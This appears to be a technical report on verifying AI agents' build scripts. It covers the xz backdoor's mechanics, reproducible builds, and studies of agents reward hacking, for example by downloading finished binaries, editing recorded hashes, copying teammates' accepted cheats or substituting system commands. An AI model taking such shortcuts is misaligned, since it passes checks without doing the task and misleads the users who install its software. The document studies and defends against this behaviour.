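The models in these cases failed at their task, whereas the attacker behind the xz backdoor used the build script to do a second job in secret. Freund (2024) reported the backdoor to a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had noticed that logins over ssh, the standard way to control a distant computer, used too much processor time on machines running a development version of Debian. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

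Freund at first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package. Rebuilders could have detected such tampering. But the malicious code came from the xz project itself, in the release archive that a maintainer known as Jia Tan had published.

Like many C projects, xz builds in stages. As *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains, a tool called Autoconf first generates a script named `configure`, which examines the machine and then writes the Makefile. Projects often include some of these build files in their release archives, so an archive normally differs a little from the public repository.

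Jia Tan split the attack between the two places. The repository held the malicious machine code, disguised as compressed sample files for testing xz. The archive alone held the trigger, a few altered lines in a build file called `build-to-host.m4`. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, worked out what happened when somebody built the package:

1. During `configure`, the altered lines searched the source folder for a text pattern that only one sample file contained.
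2. They swapped some characters in that file back to their proper places, decompressed the result and ran it as a script.
3. This script extracted a longer one from another sample file.
4. The longer script checked its surroundings. It went on only if it found Linux on a 64-bit Intel-type processor, the usual GNU compiler and linker, and signs that a Debian or RPM package was under construction. (RPM is the package format of Fedora and several other distributions.)
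5. It then edited the Makefile so that the build added the hidden machine code to xz's library, liblzma.

On Debian and Fedora, the ssh server loads liblzma indirectly. The hidden code in liblzma then replaced the function that checks login keys, which let the holder of one particular key run any command on the machine.

Jia Tan had changed the source s and the build script b before anyone built anything, so an honest run of B(s, b, d, u) produced the backdoor, and honest rebuilds reproduced it. Suozzo, of Google's OSS Rebuild, says the artefact was compromised and "fully reproducible". Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that reproducibility "does not help" when the build starts from a compromised archive.

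The condition in step 4 made a match even more likely. Freund thought it was meant to hinder investigators, since anyone who compiled the archive outside a packaging system got a clean library. But a distribution's rebuilders recreate the packaging environment as closely as they can, so the trigger would work in their builds too.

Comparing builds from two sources can reveal a backdoor that repeated builds from one source miss, but it can easily miss the backdoor too. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built xz 5.6.1 on Nix from the release archive and again from the repository. The two copies of liblzma were identical because the backdoor is triggered only in builds of Debian or RPM packages, which Nix does not make. When Malka set a variable that RPM builds normally set, the library from the archive was 258 KB and the one from the repository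 was 210 KB, and the larger one contained a function documented in analyses of the backdoor. Repeating the archive build would not have revealed this, since xz had been bit-for-bit reproducible in all 17 snapshots of Nix that Malka tested.

Building from the repository would have removed this trigger, but distributions often did not do so. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only 10 used the archive that a code-hosting site generates automatically from the repository. They could not determine the archive's origin for 9, and the rest used archives the projects published separately.

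It is also unclear whether reviewers would have caught the trigger in the repository. A Reproducible Builds developer known as kpcyrd proposed that Debian stop accepting generated build files as source. In *New supply-chain security tool*, Bunk (2024) replied that Debian had regenerated those files when it built the backdoored package. The malicious file was ordinary source text, in the form programmers edit. Bunk attached it and asked whether the reader could have found the malicious part without knowing there was one. Cox calls the changes "fairly plausible". One command looks as if it deals with line endings but only prints a file.

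According to Debian's security advisory on xz-utils (Bonaccorso, 2024), no stable release of Debian was known to be affected. But some of the machines that built Debian's packages had been running the bad version of xz and could have altered other packages. In its March 2024 report, Reproducible Builds describes how the developer Vagrant Cascadian rebuilt recent Debian security updates. Rebuilding could not detect the backdoor in xz itself, but every package Cascadian tested came out bit-for-bit identical to the published one, which was good evidence that the compromised machines had not altered them.

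Jia Tan also sabotaged a second build file, with a single character. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, had given xz support for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program limit its own access to files. The build script checks whether a machine has Landlock by compiling a short test program, and it leaves the feature out if the program fails to compile. Velvindron (2024), replying to Freund's message two days later, traced a stray full stop in this test program to Jia Tan. The full stop prevented the program from compiling on any machine. In his note on the fix, Collin wrote, "It never enabled it." The fix was released in version 5.6.2, according to Landlock's newsletter.

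This small act of sabotage is closer than the backdoor to what an agent might do. The build finishes, xz compresses files as it should and every rebuild matches, but a protection is missing. Someone could type a stray full stop by accident. An agent that writes a faulty test for an optional feature produces the same result, and it has no reason to look again because the build succeeded.

### When a matching hash is the target

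Tests shape agents' work more closely than they shape the work of most human authors. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. In use, an agent often works in a loop that ends when a test passes, as Vibenix does.

If the test doesn't capture the whole task, some of what passes will be wrong. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets its reward without completing the intended task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming jobs, notes that earlier researchers had observed this in leading models, and it treats everything the agent writes as potentially hostile. Its graders ignore any finished program the agent leaves and build a new one from the agent's source. They run it under a user account that cannot read the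 expected answers. If the build fails, or fewer tests run than the benchmark declares, the agent gets no credit for that step. Counting tests this way might have exposed the checks that apparently never ran on Vibenix's packages.

A reproducibility test is unusually easy to pass with an incorrect build. The condition B(s, b, d, u₁) = B(s, b, d, u₂) holds for every script whose output is constant, including one that ignores s. An agent that aims only to make two builds match could remove the part of the program that varies between builds, or have the script copy in a file the agent compiled earlier.

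An agent could make a more tempting mistake with GBrowse, the genome viewer that failed Debian's reproducibility test because of the random secret key in its package. If asked to make GBrowse reproducible, the agent might replace the random key with a fixed one. That would be the smallest change that passes the test, but it would hide the flaw without repairing it.

Matching a published reference artefact is much harder to do by accident, since an empty file won't match. It is still easy to do by cheating:

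```
curl -fsSo tally https://example.org/releases/tally
```

This script downloads the finished program, so its artefact has the right hash every time. Trainers of coding agents already look for a similar trick. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent, with detectors that count it as a hack if the agent fetches the project's own fix for the bug it is supposed to repair. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other shortcuts open to coding agents. One is changing the expected outputs, which for a build would mean editing the recorded hash or excluding mismatched files from the comparison. Another is writing code that works only for the visible tests, as a script would if it copied `wc` to pass a test on plain text.

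A simple model suggests where to expect such shortcuts. Suppose that each attempt has a probability g of producing a genuine build and a probability h of producing a shortcut that passes the test. Otherwise the attempt fails and the agent tries again. If the attempts are independent and the agent may continue until it passes, the chance that it ends with a shortcut is

h + (1 − g − h)h + (1 − g − h)²h + … = h / (g + h)

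For an easy package with g = 50% and h = 1%, this is about 2%. For a hard one with g = 1% and the same h, it is 50%. The agent is equally inclined to cheat on both, but genuine solutions to the hard package are so rare that a shortcut is just as likely to come first. GPT-5-mini's substitution fits this pattern because it came after the model had struggled with 22-year-old code, but one case is only an illustration. Training on the same test could raise h, and a stricter test lowers it.

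An agent can cause this without intending to deceive anyone. GPT-5-mini stated in its reasoning what it was doing. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from the broader class of "unearned passes", in which an agent gets credit without meeting the requirements. In one example, an agent wrote the seven tests a user had requested, and all of them passed, but it put them in a new file when the grading rules required an existing one. The researchers blamed the specification or the grader and did not count it as hacking. A wrong artefact is just as bad for someone who installs the program in either case, but the remedy differs, because a clearer request would prevent the misunderstanding but might do little against a shortcut.

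### Trusting the author instead

Since a rebuild can't check the script, users have mostly trusted the people who wrote it. Lins and colleagues examine the grounds for that trust. An employer knows who an employee is and can go to court over sabotage, but they consider this rather weak protection because a careful attacker can always pass the damage off as a mistake. Volunteers on open-source projects earn trust through a record of useful contributions. Debian also requires existing maintainers to meet a new maintainer and look at an identity document before the new maintainer's signing key is accepted.

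These reasons for trusting a script's author apply poorly to an agent, which has no job, money or reputation to lose. The developer who accepts its script does, but may not have read it. A record of good work is a reason to trust the next script only if the same author writes it, and a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight without renaming the product.

An agent's record could be better than a person's in one respect, because an agent can be tried on many more packages. Monis and colleagues had Vibenix package 466 programs, which nobody could ask of a new maintainer as a trial. But such a record is only as good as the test behind it. Vibenix with Claude Haiku 4.5 has an excellent record on whether packages build (95.3%) but, without refinement, a poor one on whether they work.

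Defenders of agents can reply that human authors make mistakes too, and that some lie. The xz case strongly supports this reply. Jia Tan began contributing to xz in 2021, and Lins and colleagues know of nothing malicious in the first contributions. In 2022 somebody using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list about slow releases and pressured Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. By that December Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

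The xz attacker relied mainly on trust in Jia Tan, and that reputation then helped outside the project too. Google's OSS-Fuzz service searches open-source programs for bugs by feeding them unusual inputs. Jia Tan submitted a request to switch off a feature in the service's xz builds that the backdoor would later need. A bot marked the request as ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz with a history of contributions, and the change went through quickly.

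Human and agent authors aren't necessarily equally risky. The reply is right that a human name on a build script was never proof of anything, and that rebuilds can't detect the problem in Jia Tan's script any better than in an agent's. But Jia Tan's attack took more than two years, several apparent identities and great technical skill, all for one project. Few people could do that, and even fewer would choose to. An agent can produce a broken or evasive script without an attacker or any extra effort. This can happen wherever people use agents for builds, and if thousands of projects use the same model, they may all get the same fault.

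On the other hand, the agents' known shortcuts are much easier to spot. Jia Tan hid machine code in scrambled test files and spread the edits through the Makefile. GPT-5-mini made a folder of links that anyone could have seen by listing its contents. But someone has to look, and Soualhi and Suleiman found that maintainers often merge agents' changes without a comment or a formal review. Shortcuts may also become harder to spot as models improve, because an agent that can write a more complicated build script can also take a less obvious shortcut.

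## Can a second run or a second model serve as an independent check?

Independent rebuilders cannot provide a second opinion on an agent's build script, because only their machines are independent and they all run the same script.

A second opinion on the agent's build script, b, requires a second author. If that author writes another script, b′, for the same source, a mistake in b can show up as a difference between the artefacts the two scripts produce. Even a faulty b′ is useful, as long as its faults differ from those in b. The easiest option is to use the same agent in a new conversation as the second author. Using a model from another company takes little more effort.

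### The same task, given again

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) measured how much agents agree with each other and with themselves. They gave 50 programming tasks, such as a spell checker and an image resizer, to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++. This produced 600 projects. Claude Code then did its 200 tasks twice more in fresh conversations, bringing the total to 1,000.

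The researchers asked the agent to pin every dependency, direct or indirect, to an exact version. When a project failed in a clean container, they pasted the error message back to the agent, up to ten times. For each project they recorded the packages the agent declared in its first list, the packages the package manager had installed by the end, and the packages the program loaded when it ran. They identified the last group by logging every file the program opened.

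Every agent eventually got at least 94% of the projects in each language to run. First attempts succeeded much less often, and the agents had trouble with different languages. Claude Code succeeded on its first attempt in only 18% of the Java tasks, while Gemini did so in 32% of the Python tasks but 80% of the C++ tasks.

The lists were often inaccurate even when the program worked. The JavaScript programs never loaded about 49% of the packages the agents had declared, and about 62% of the packages they did load were undeclared. Although the prompt had asked for indirect dependencies too, the package manager installed an average of 11 packages for each one on the agent's list in JavaScript, 4 in Java and 2 in Python. A separate lock file might have recorded the missing packages, but Vangala and Malik read only the main list.

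They measured agreement by dividing the number of packages that two lists share by the number that appear on either. If one list contains zlib and curl and the other zlib and OpenSSL, the score is one third. Codex and Gemini scored 0.073 in JavaScript, or about 7%. Agreement was highest in Python, but even there no pair of agents reached 50%.

| Language | Pairs of agents' lists with nothing in common | Claude Code's average agreement with itself | Packages named in at least one of its three runs | Packages named in all three |
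|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.0% | 0.113 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Java | 56.2% | 0.138 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| JavaScript | 63.3% | 0.068 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| C++ | 57.7% | 0.093 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

Claude Code did not declare the same packages in all three runs in any of the 183 cases that Vangala and Malik could compare. In JavaScript, its package lists matched each other no more closely from run to run than Codex's lists matched Gemini's. These comparisons ignore version numbers, so the real agreement was even lower.

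The scores overstate how much some of the disagreement matters. An empty list scores zero against any non-empty list, and the agents differed in how often they declared outside packages. Claude Code declared at least one for 92% of the tasks that a language's standard library could handle, while Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript. The agents also wrote the programs themselves, and different programs need different packages. An agent that writes a build script for existing source has less freedom. `tally.c`, the word counter, calls zlib, so every correct script must link zlib, although the agent can still choose the version.

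Even so, a disagreement between two runs is poor evidence of a fault, because nearly all of these projects worked. Agreement can also be misleading. In 46 JavaScript projects, the agent declared yargs, a package that reads command-line options, but the program never loaded it in the logged run. Two agents with this habit would both declare yargs even if neither needed it.

### Why the same request gives different scripts

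A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. If the model gives `-O2` a probability of 60% and `-O3` 30%, repeated runs will produce both. Each choice also affects the probabilities of later tokens.

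An operator can fix the random numbers with a seed, or set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most likely token, but neither guarantees the same text on a second run. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a much smaller difference can change which one ranks higher.

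In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation mainly to batching, though programmers had previously attributed it to rounding and parallel processing in general. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains their finding, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch a request lands in.

Their remedy was a set of *batch-invariant* routines, which are slower but give the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which making one of eleven simultaneous requests deterministic cut the whole server's output by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slow routines. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation and rolls back when the two differ. The slowdown then falls mostly on the requests that need deterministic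 output. *CoRun* (2026) argues that full batch invariance is stricter than necessary and gets repeatable output by controlling how the server schedules requests.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from such work that exact repetition of large models is "a *tractable engineering problem*". An agent's run is harder to repeat than a single answer because the agent reads error messages, directory listings and web pages as it works, and these can change. For example, a package registry may list a new version the next day. Repeating the run exactly would require a recording of everything the agent read.

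### What an exact repeat would prove

Suppose an AI company solved these problems and could replay a whole session. The writing of the script would then be a function too:

b = W(m, q, x, r)

Here m is the model, q the user's request, x everything the agent read while working, and r the random numbers. Anyone with the same four inputs would get exactly the same script. This would be a reproducible build in which the artefact is the script itself rather than the software it builds.

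An exact replay would prove that this model wrote this script in response to this request, and that nobody edited it afterwards. This would be useful because an attacker could no longer add a line to the script and blame the agent. But when GPT-5-mini could not compile the 2003 commands, it linked the system's own commands into a folder instead. An exact replay would repeat that substitution, so the more closely a second run repeats the first, the less it can reveal about such problems.

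A tester who wants a second opinion has to change r and accept a different script. How independent that script is depends on whether a model's mistakes change when its wording does. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. They took the majority output of three solutions on each test. Voting achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the solutions came from one model, and 44% when they came from different models. Rewording the prompt made hardly any difference.

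### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's second compiler

Programmers faced a similar problem with compilers long before language models wrote code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described it in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He changed a C compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he made a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source.

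Thompson compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source. The bad compiler still put the back door into every compiler and login program it built from the clean source. If all rebuilders used this compiler, their builds would match despite the back door.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, shows how a second compiler can expose the attack. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s_A and the second compiler T, and write c(s, X) for the file that compiler X produces from source s. The test has three steps:

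1. Compile A's source with T to get c(s_A, T). This new compiler should behave like A, but its bits will differ, because T translates C in its own way.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with the new compiler, to get c(s_A, c(s_A, T)). A compiler that behaves like A should produce what A produces from the same source.
3. Compare this second result with A. If they are identical bit for bit, A contains nothing that its source doesn't.

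Before the test, A should compile its own source and reproduce itself exactly. This is a control, because a compiler that can't do so would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it.

Wheeler assumes that T gives the source the same meaning as A does, that the options and other inputs that affect the result are equivalent, and that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The person running the test also needs reason to believe that T does not contain the same hidden trick as A. T may be slow, old or even malicious in some other way. Wheeler recommends a compiler with a separate history, ideally one that A never compiled, and demonstrates the method on the small compiler tcc, with gcc as T.

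A successful test shows only that the compiler matches its source. Wheeler notes that the source may still contain errors or malicious code. The method therefore has the same limit as a reproducible build, although it removes the shared compiler as a weak point.

### Why two correct scripts rarely match

Wheeler's first step produces a compiler that should behave like A but has different bits. The second step tests whether the two compilers behave the same by checking whether they produce the same file, which is easy. Two models' scripts for `tally` also produce two programs that should behave alike, but `tally` counts words and doesn't build anything, so there is no second step in which the bits have to match.

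The two models might write these commands:

```
cc -O2 -o tally tally.c -lz
gcc -O3 -g -static -o tally tally.c -lz
```

Both are correct. The second optimises harder, adds information for debugging and copies the libraries into the program, so the artefacts differ greatly.

Suppose two authors have five such choices to make and agree on each one 70% of the time. If the choices are independent, two correct scripts match with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Suppose also that each author is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, and that a wrong script never matches. Of 1,000 pairs, 810 then consist of two correct scripts, and only 136 of those match. The other 674 are false alarms. Another 190 pairs differ because at least one script is wrong, so 78% of the 864 mismatches are false alarms.

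Normalised equivalence, which ignores differences judged harmless, would help with timestamps and file order but not with `-O3`, which changes the machine code itself. Wheeler considers inexact comparisons and warns that showing the differences to be harmless is "extremely difficult" when an attacker may have caused them.

A tester could instead tell both models which compiler, options and dependency versions to use. Correct scripts would then produce matching builds far more often. But the tester, not the models, would be making those decisions, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake in them. For example, if the instructions named a vulnerable version of zlib, both scripts would install it.

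### Programs that people wrote separately

The remaining option is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they do. Engineers have tried this since the 1970s in a method called *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the answer that most of the programs produce. The case for this method depends on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes.

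Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

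The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If pᵢ is the share of tests that version i fails, and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail the same test is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − ∑ pᵢ ∏(1 − pⱼ)

where the last product covers every version j other than i. The second term is the chance that no version fails, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies about 126 shared failures in a million tests. They observed 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of the tests eight versions failed together.

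They traced some of the shared failures to particular faults. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with rounded numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student forgot one of the two ways they can. The students had not copied from one another, but the same parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Every shared fault in the first analysis involved students from both universities.

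Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of inaccuracy. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests, not that it fails.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

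The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs in all three languages and from several agents made this mistake. Changing the agent did not guarantee different failures. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. However, none of Codex's accepted programs failed.

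Voting still helped, though it appears to have removed the individual mistakes and left the shared one almost unchanged. A single program failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a majority vote of three. Of all 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The other groups failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419 times, which is also the number of tests that programs in the same language had failed together.

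Nogueira and colleagues got a less encouraging result from their contest problems. Solutions that had passed a few basic tests were right 88% of the time, and groups of five raised this to 91%. No combination of models beat the best single model. They also read roughly 650 faulty solutions and found that programs which failed different tests often had the same fault, so comparing which tests programs fail can make their authors look more independent than they are.

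Shared mistakes are common outside programming too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

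It isn't clear whether better models will be more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. The first study counted how often two models chose the same wrong option, while the second counted how often two programs failed the same test. The second study is closer to build scripts, but it left out the strongest models.

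None of these researchers studied build scripts. The C++ projects in Vangala and Malik's study give the nearest evidence, which supports using a different model. Claude Code failed at the first attempt on 32 tasks, in 28 cases because it relied on a library such as OpenSSL already being installed. The same mistake caused 5 of Codex's 28 first-attempt failures and none of Gemini's 10. For this fault, a second script written by Gemini would have been a good check on Claude Code's, while one from another run of Claude Code would probably have been a poor check.

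### Two authors who are each wrong 10% of the time

If two authors each write a wrong script 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. A shared cause of mistakes would raise that rate.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a misleading README, accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points. In 3% of cases it leads both authors astray. In the other 97%, each author must be wrong with some probability x that brings the total back to 10%:

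0.03 + 0.97x = 0.10, so x ≈ 0.072

The chance that both are wrong is then

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%, more than three times the figure for independent authors. Each author is as good as before.

| Share of the 10 points with a common cause | Two authors both wrong | Three authors all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
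| 10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A third script author helps a great deal if mistakes are independent, but adds little if most of the risk comes from a common cause. Adding authors cannot reduce the risk below the part that comes from shared mistakes. If all the mistakes are shared, several authors are no better as a check than several rebuilders running the same script.

A comparison works somewhat better than the table suggests, because two authors who go wrong for separate reasons will usually produce different artefacts, and the tester will at least see a mismatch. The dangerous cases are the 3% in which they go wrong together.

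Pairs of scripts that share a mistake can also be the most likely to match. Two correct scripts for `tally` can differ in optimisation level and much else, but two scripts that download the finished program from the same address always produce the same file. Suppose that all the shared mistakes are shortcuts like this, and that pairs of correct scripts match 17% of the time, as before. Of 1,000 pairs, about 835 are correct on both sides and 140 of those match, along with the 30 pairs of shortcuts. Nearly 18% of the matches would then be wrong, compared with 10% of single scripts, so a bit-for-bit match would be worse evidence of correctness than a single unchecked script. The tester can avoid this by first ruling out scripts that don't compile the source.

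### When the second agent has seen the first one's work

All these figures describe authors who worked separately. Agents on the same project often read each other's files, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how quickly this can destroy their independence. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid gave them programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

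Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record said an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. A teammate's warning in the team chat worked well before the cheat had been accepted, when the cheating rate was 20%, but much less well afterwards, when it was 82%.

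The model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites other researchers who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and did not test builds. But a software project resembles Vaid's shared record because the repository contains the first agent's build script, and a green tick from the CI service marks it as accepted. If that script downloads the finished program instead of compiling it, a second agent that reads it learns both the trick and that it passed. A badge for a successful rebuild could have the same effect.

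A tester could not detect this influence by looking for copied text. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. So two scripts that look different may share an idea that one author took from the other.

It is safer to give the second agent the source and the request, without the first script, its build log or its test results. One of Vaid's experiments suggests that a fresh start helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

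## What must be added to a rebuild to check an agent's build script?

Two models can make the same mistake in a build script even if neither has seen the other's work, so a project also needs checks that don't depend on comparing artefacts. Some of these inspect the script, some restrict or change the conditions in which it runs, and others examine what it did or produced.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make `tally`, the word-counting program, skip common words and use several processor cores at once. The agent changes `tally.c` and opens a pull request with this Makefile:

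```
tally: tally.c
	apt-get update && apt-get install -y gcc
	curl -fsSo stopwords.h https://example.org/stopwords.h
	gcc -O2 -pthread -DNO_GZIP -DTHREADS=$$(nproc) \
	  -include /opt/shared/config.h -o tally tally.c
```

The pull request also adds a workflow that builds `tally` on GitHub's machines. One line of it fetches the project's source with a ready-made step:

```
- uses: actions/checkout@v4
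```

The two files contain six faults.

| Part of the script | Fault |
|---|---|
| `install -y gcc` | gives no compiler version |
| `curl` | downloads a word list that nothing checks |
| `-DNO_GZIP` | leaves out support for compressed files |
| `$$(nproc)` | fixes the number of threads at the build machine's number of cores |
| `/opt/shared/config.h` | is a file outside the project |
| `@v4` | is a movable tag, and an old version |

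The agent added `-DNO_GZIP` to get past a zlib error. Its own test, which counts words in a plain text file, passes. An immediate rebuild in the same container matches the first build.

### Reading the script's text

The check that takes the least effort is a scanner such as Sniffer. In this Makefile, it could find the web address, the path outside the project and the missing compiler version within seconds. Somebody then has to sort the real faults from the false alarms. A scanner is unlikely to flag `-DNO_GZIP`, because projects leave out features for good reasons and the script doesn't contain the user's request.

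Another kind of text check runs while the agent is still writing. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a program that stops agents from declaring old versions of dependencies. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. Many harnesses let users attach their own program, called a *hook*, which runs before a command and can block it.

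YUL is such a hook. When the agent tries to save a dependency list or install a specific package version, YUL looks up the newest stable release in the public registry. It blocks the step if the agent chose an older version, gave a range that excludes the newest one, or named a package that doesn't exist. For example, if the agent writes `numpy==1.26.4`, YUL reports that the newest version is 2.5.4, and the agent tries again.

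Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks, ten for each of six package ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning dependencies. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times with YUL and three times without, for 720 runs in total. The table shows how often the agents declared an outdated version without YUL, excluding runs that didn't use the expected package.

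| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions accounts for much of the total. Without it, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no command for adding a step, so both agents wrote tags such as `v4` from memory. The four ecosystems with the lowest rates have commands that look up the newest release, and the agents usually ran them. With Maven, Opus checked the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14.

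With YUL on, Opus again began with an old version in 42 runs and ended on the newest one in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek again began with an old version in 54 runs and ended on the newest one in 52 (96%). In its two failures, DeepSeek treated the correction as untrustworthy. YUL recommends releases that came out after the model's training, and DeepSeek sometimes flagged its messages as a possible *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker plants in text an agent will read. In one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist". Opus never flagged the messages this way, probably because Claude Code instructs the model to treat a hook's messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode returned them as unexplained errors.

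In one of the three Opus failures, the agent kept an old version for compatibility. This can be the right choice, as when both agents deliberately picked old releases of the programming language Kotlin for a project that had to run on Java 7. A project that uses YUL therefore needs a way to allow exceptions.

In the pull request for `tally`, YUL would fix only the `@v4` line, because it reads seven file formats and Makefiles aren't among them.

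### The newest version or a fixed one

YUL and a rebuild find different faults. YUL rejects a script with `numpy==1.26.4`, even though that script can produce identical artefacts for years. It accepts an unpinned dependency such as `numpy>=2`, because the range includes the newest release, but a rebuild a month later may install a different version.

New releases fix known security flaws, and Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. But the newest release can also be malicious. Monis and colleagues describe an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library, in which the attacker took over a maintainer's account and published versions with an extra dependency. That dependency downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. A rule that requires the newest release would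 lead the agent to choose such a version if it were the newest in the registry.

Some projects wait a few days before accepting an update, hoping someone will discover a malicious release first. Sharma and colleagues object that the delay also leaves known flaws in place for longer. The better choice depends on whether a project is at greater risk from old flaws or from new attacks.

An exact pin that somebody regularly updates removes most of the conflict between freshness and repeatability. For GitHub Actions, YUL suggests replacing `v4` with the hash of the exact commit behind version 7.0.1, with the version number in a comment. This makes the step both current and fixed, whereas `v7` would be another movable tag.

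The pin puts the version in d, the declared inputs in the formula B(s, b, d, u). An update changes d in a commit that reviewers can see, and anyone who rebuilds an older commit still gets the older version. A project that wants a waiting period can pin the newest release that is at least a week old.

Pins become outdated if nobody maintains them. Bots such as Dependabot propose updates, and Sharma and colleagues cite a finding that projects with such bots upgrade 1.6 times as often as others.

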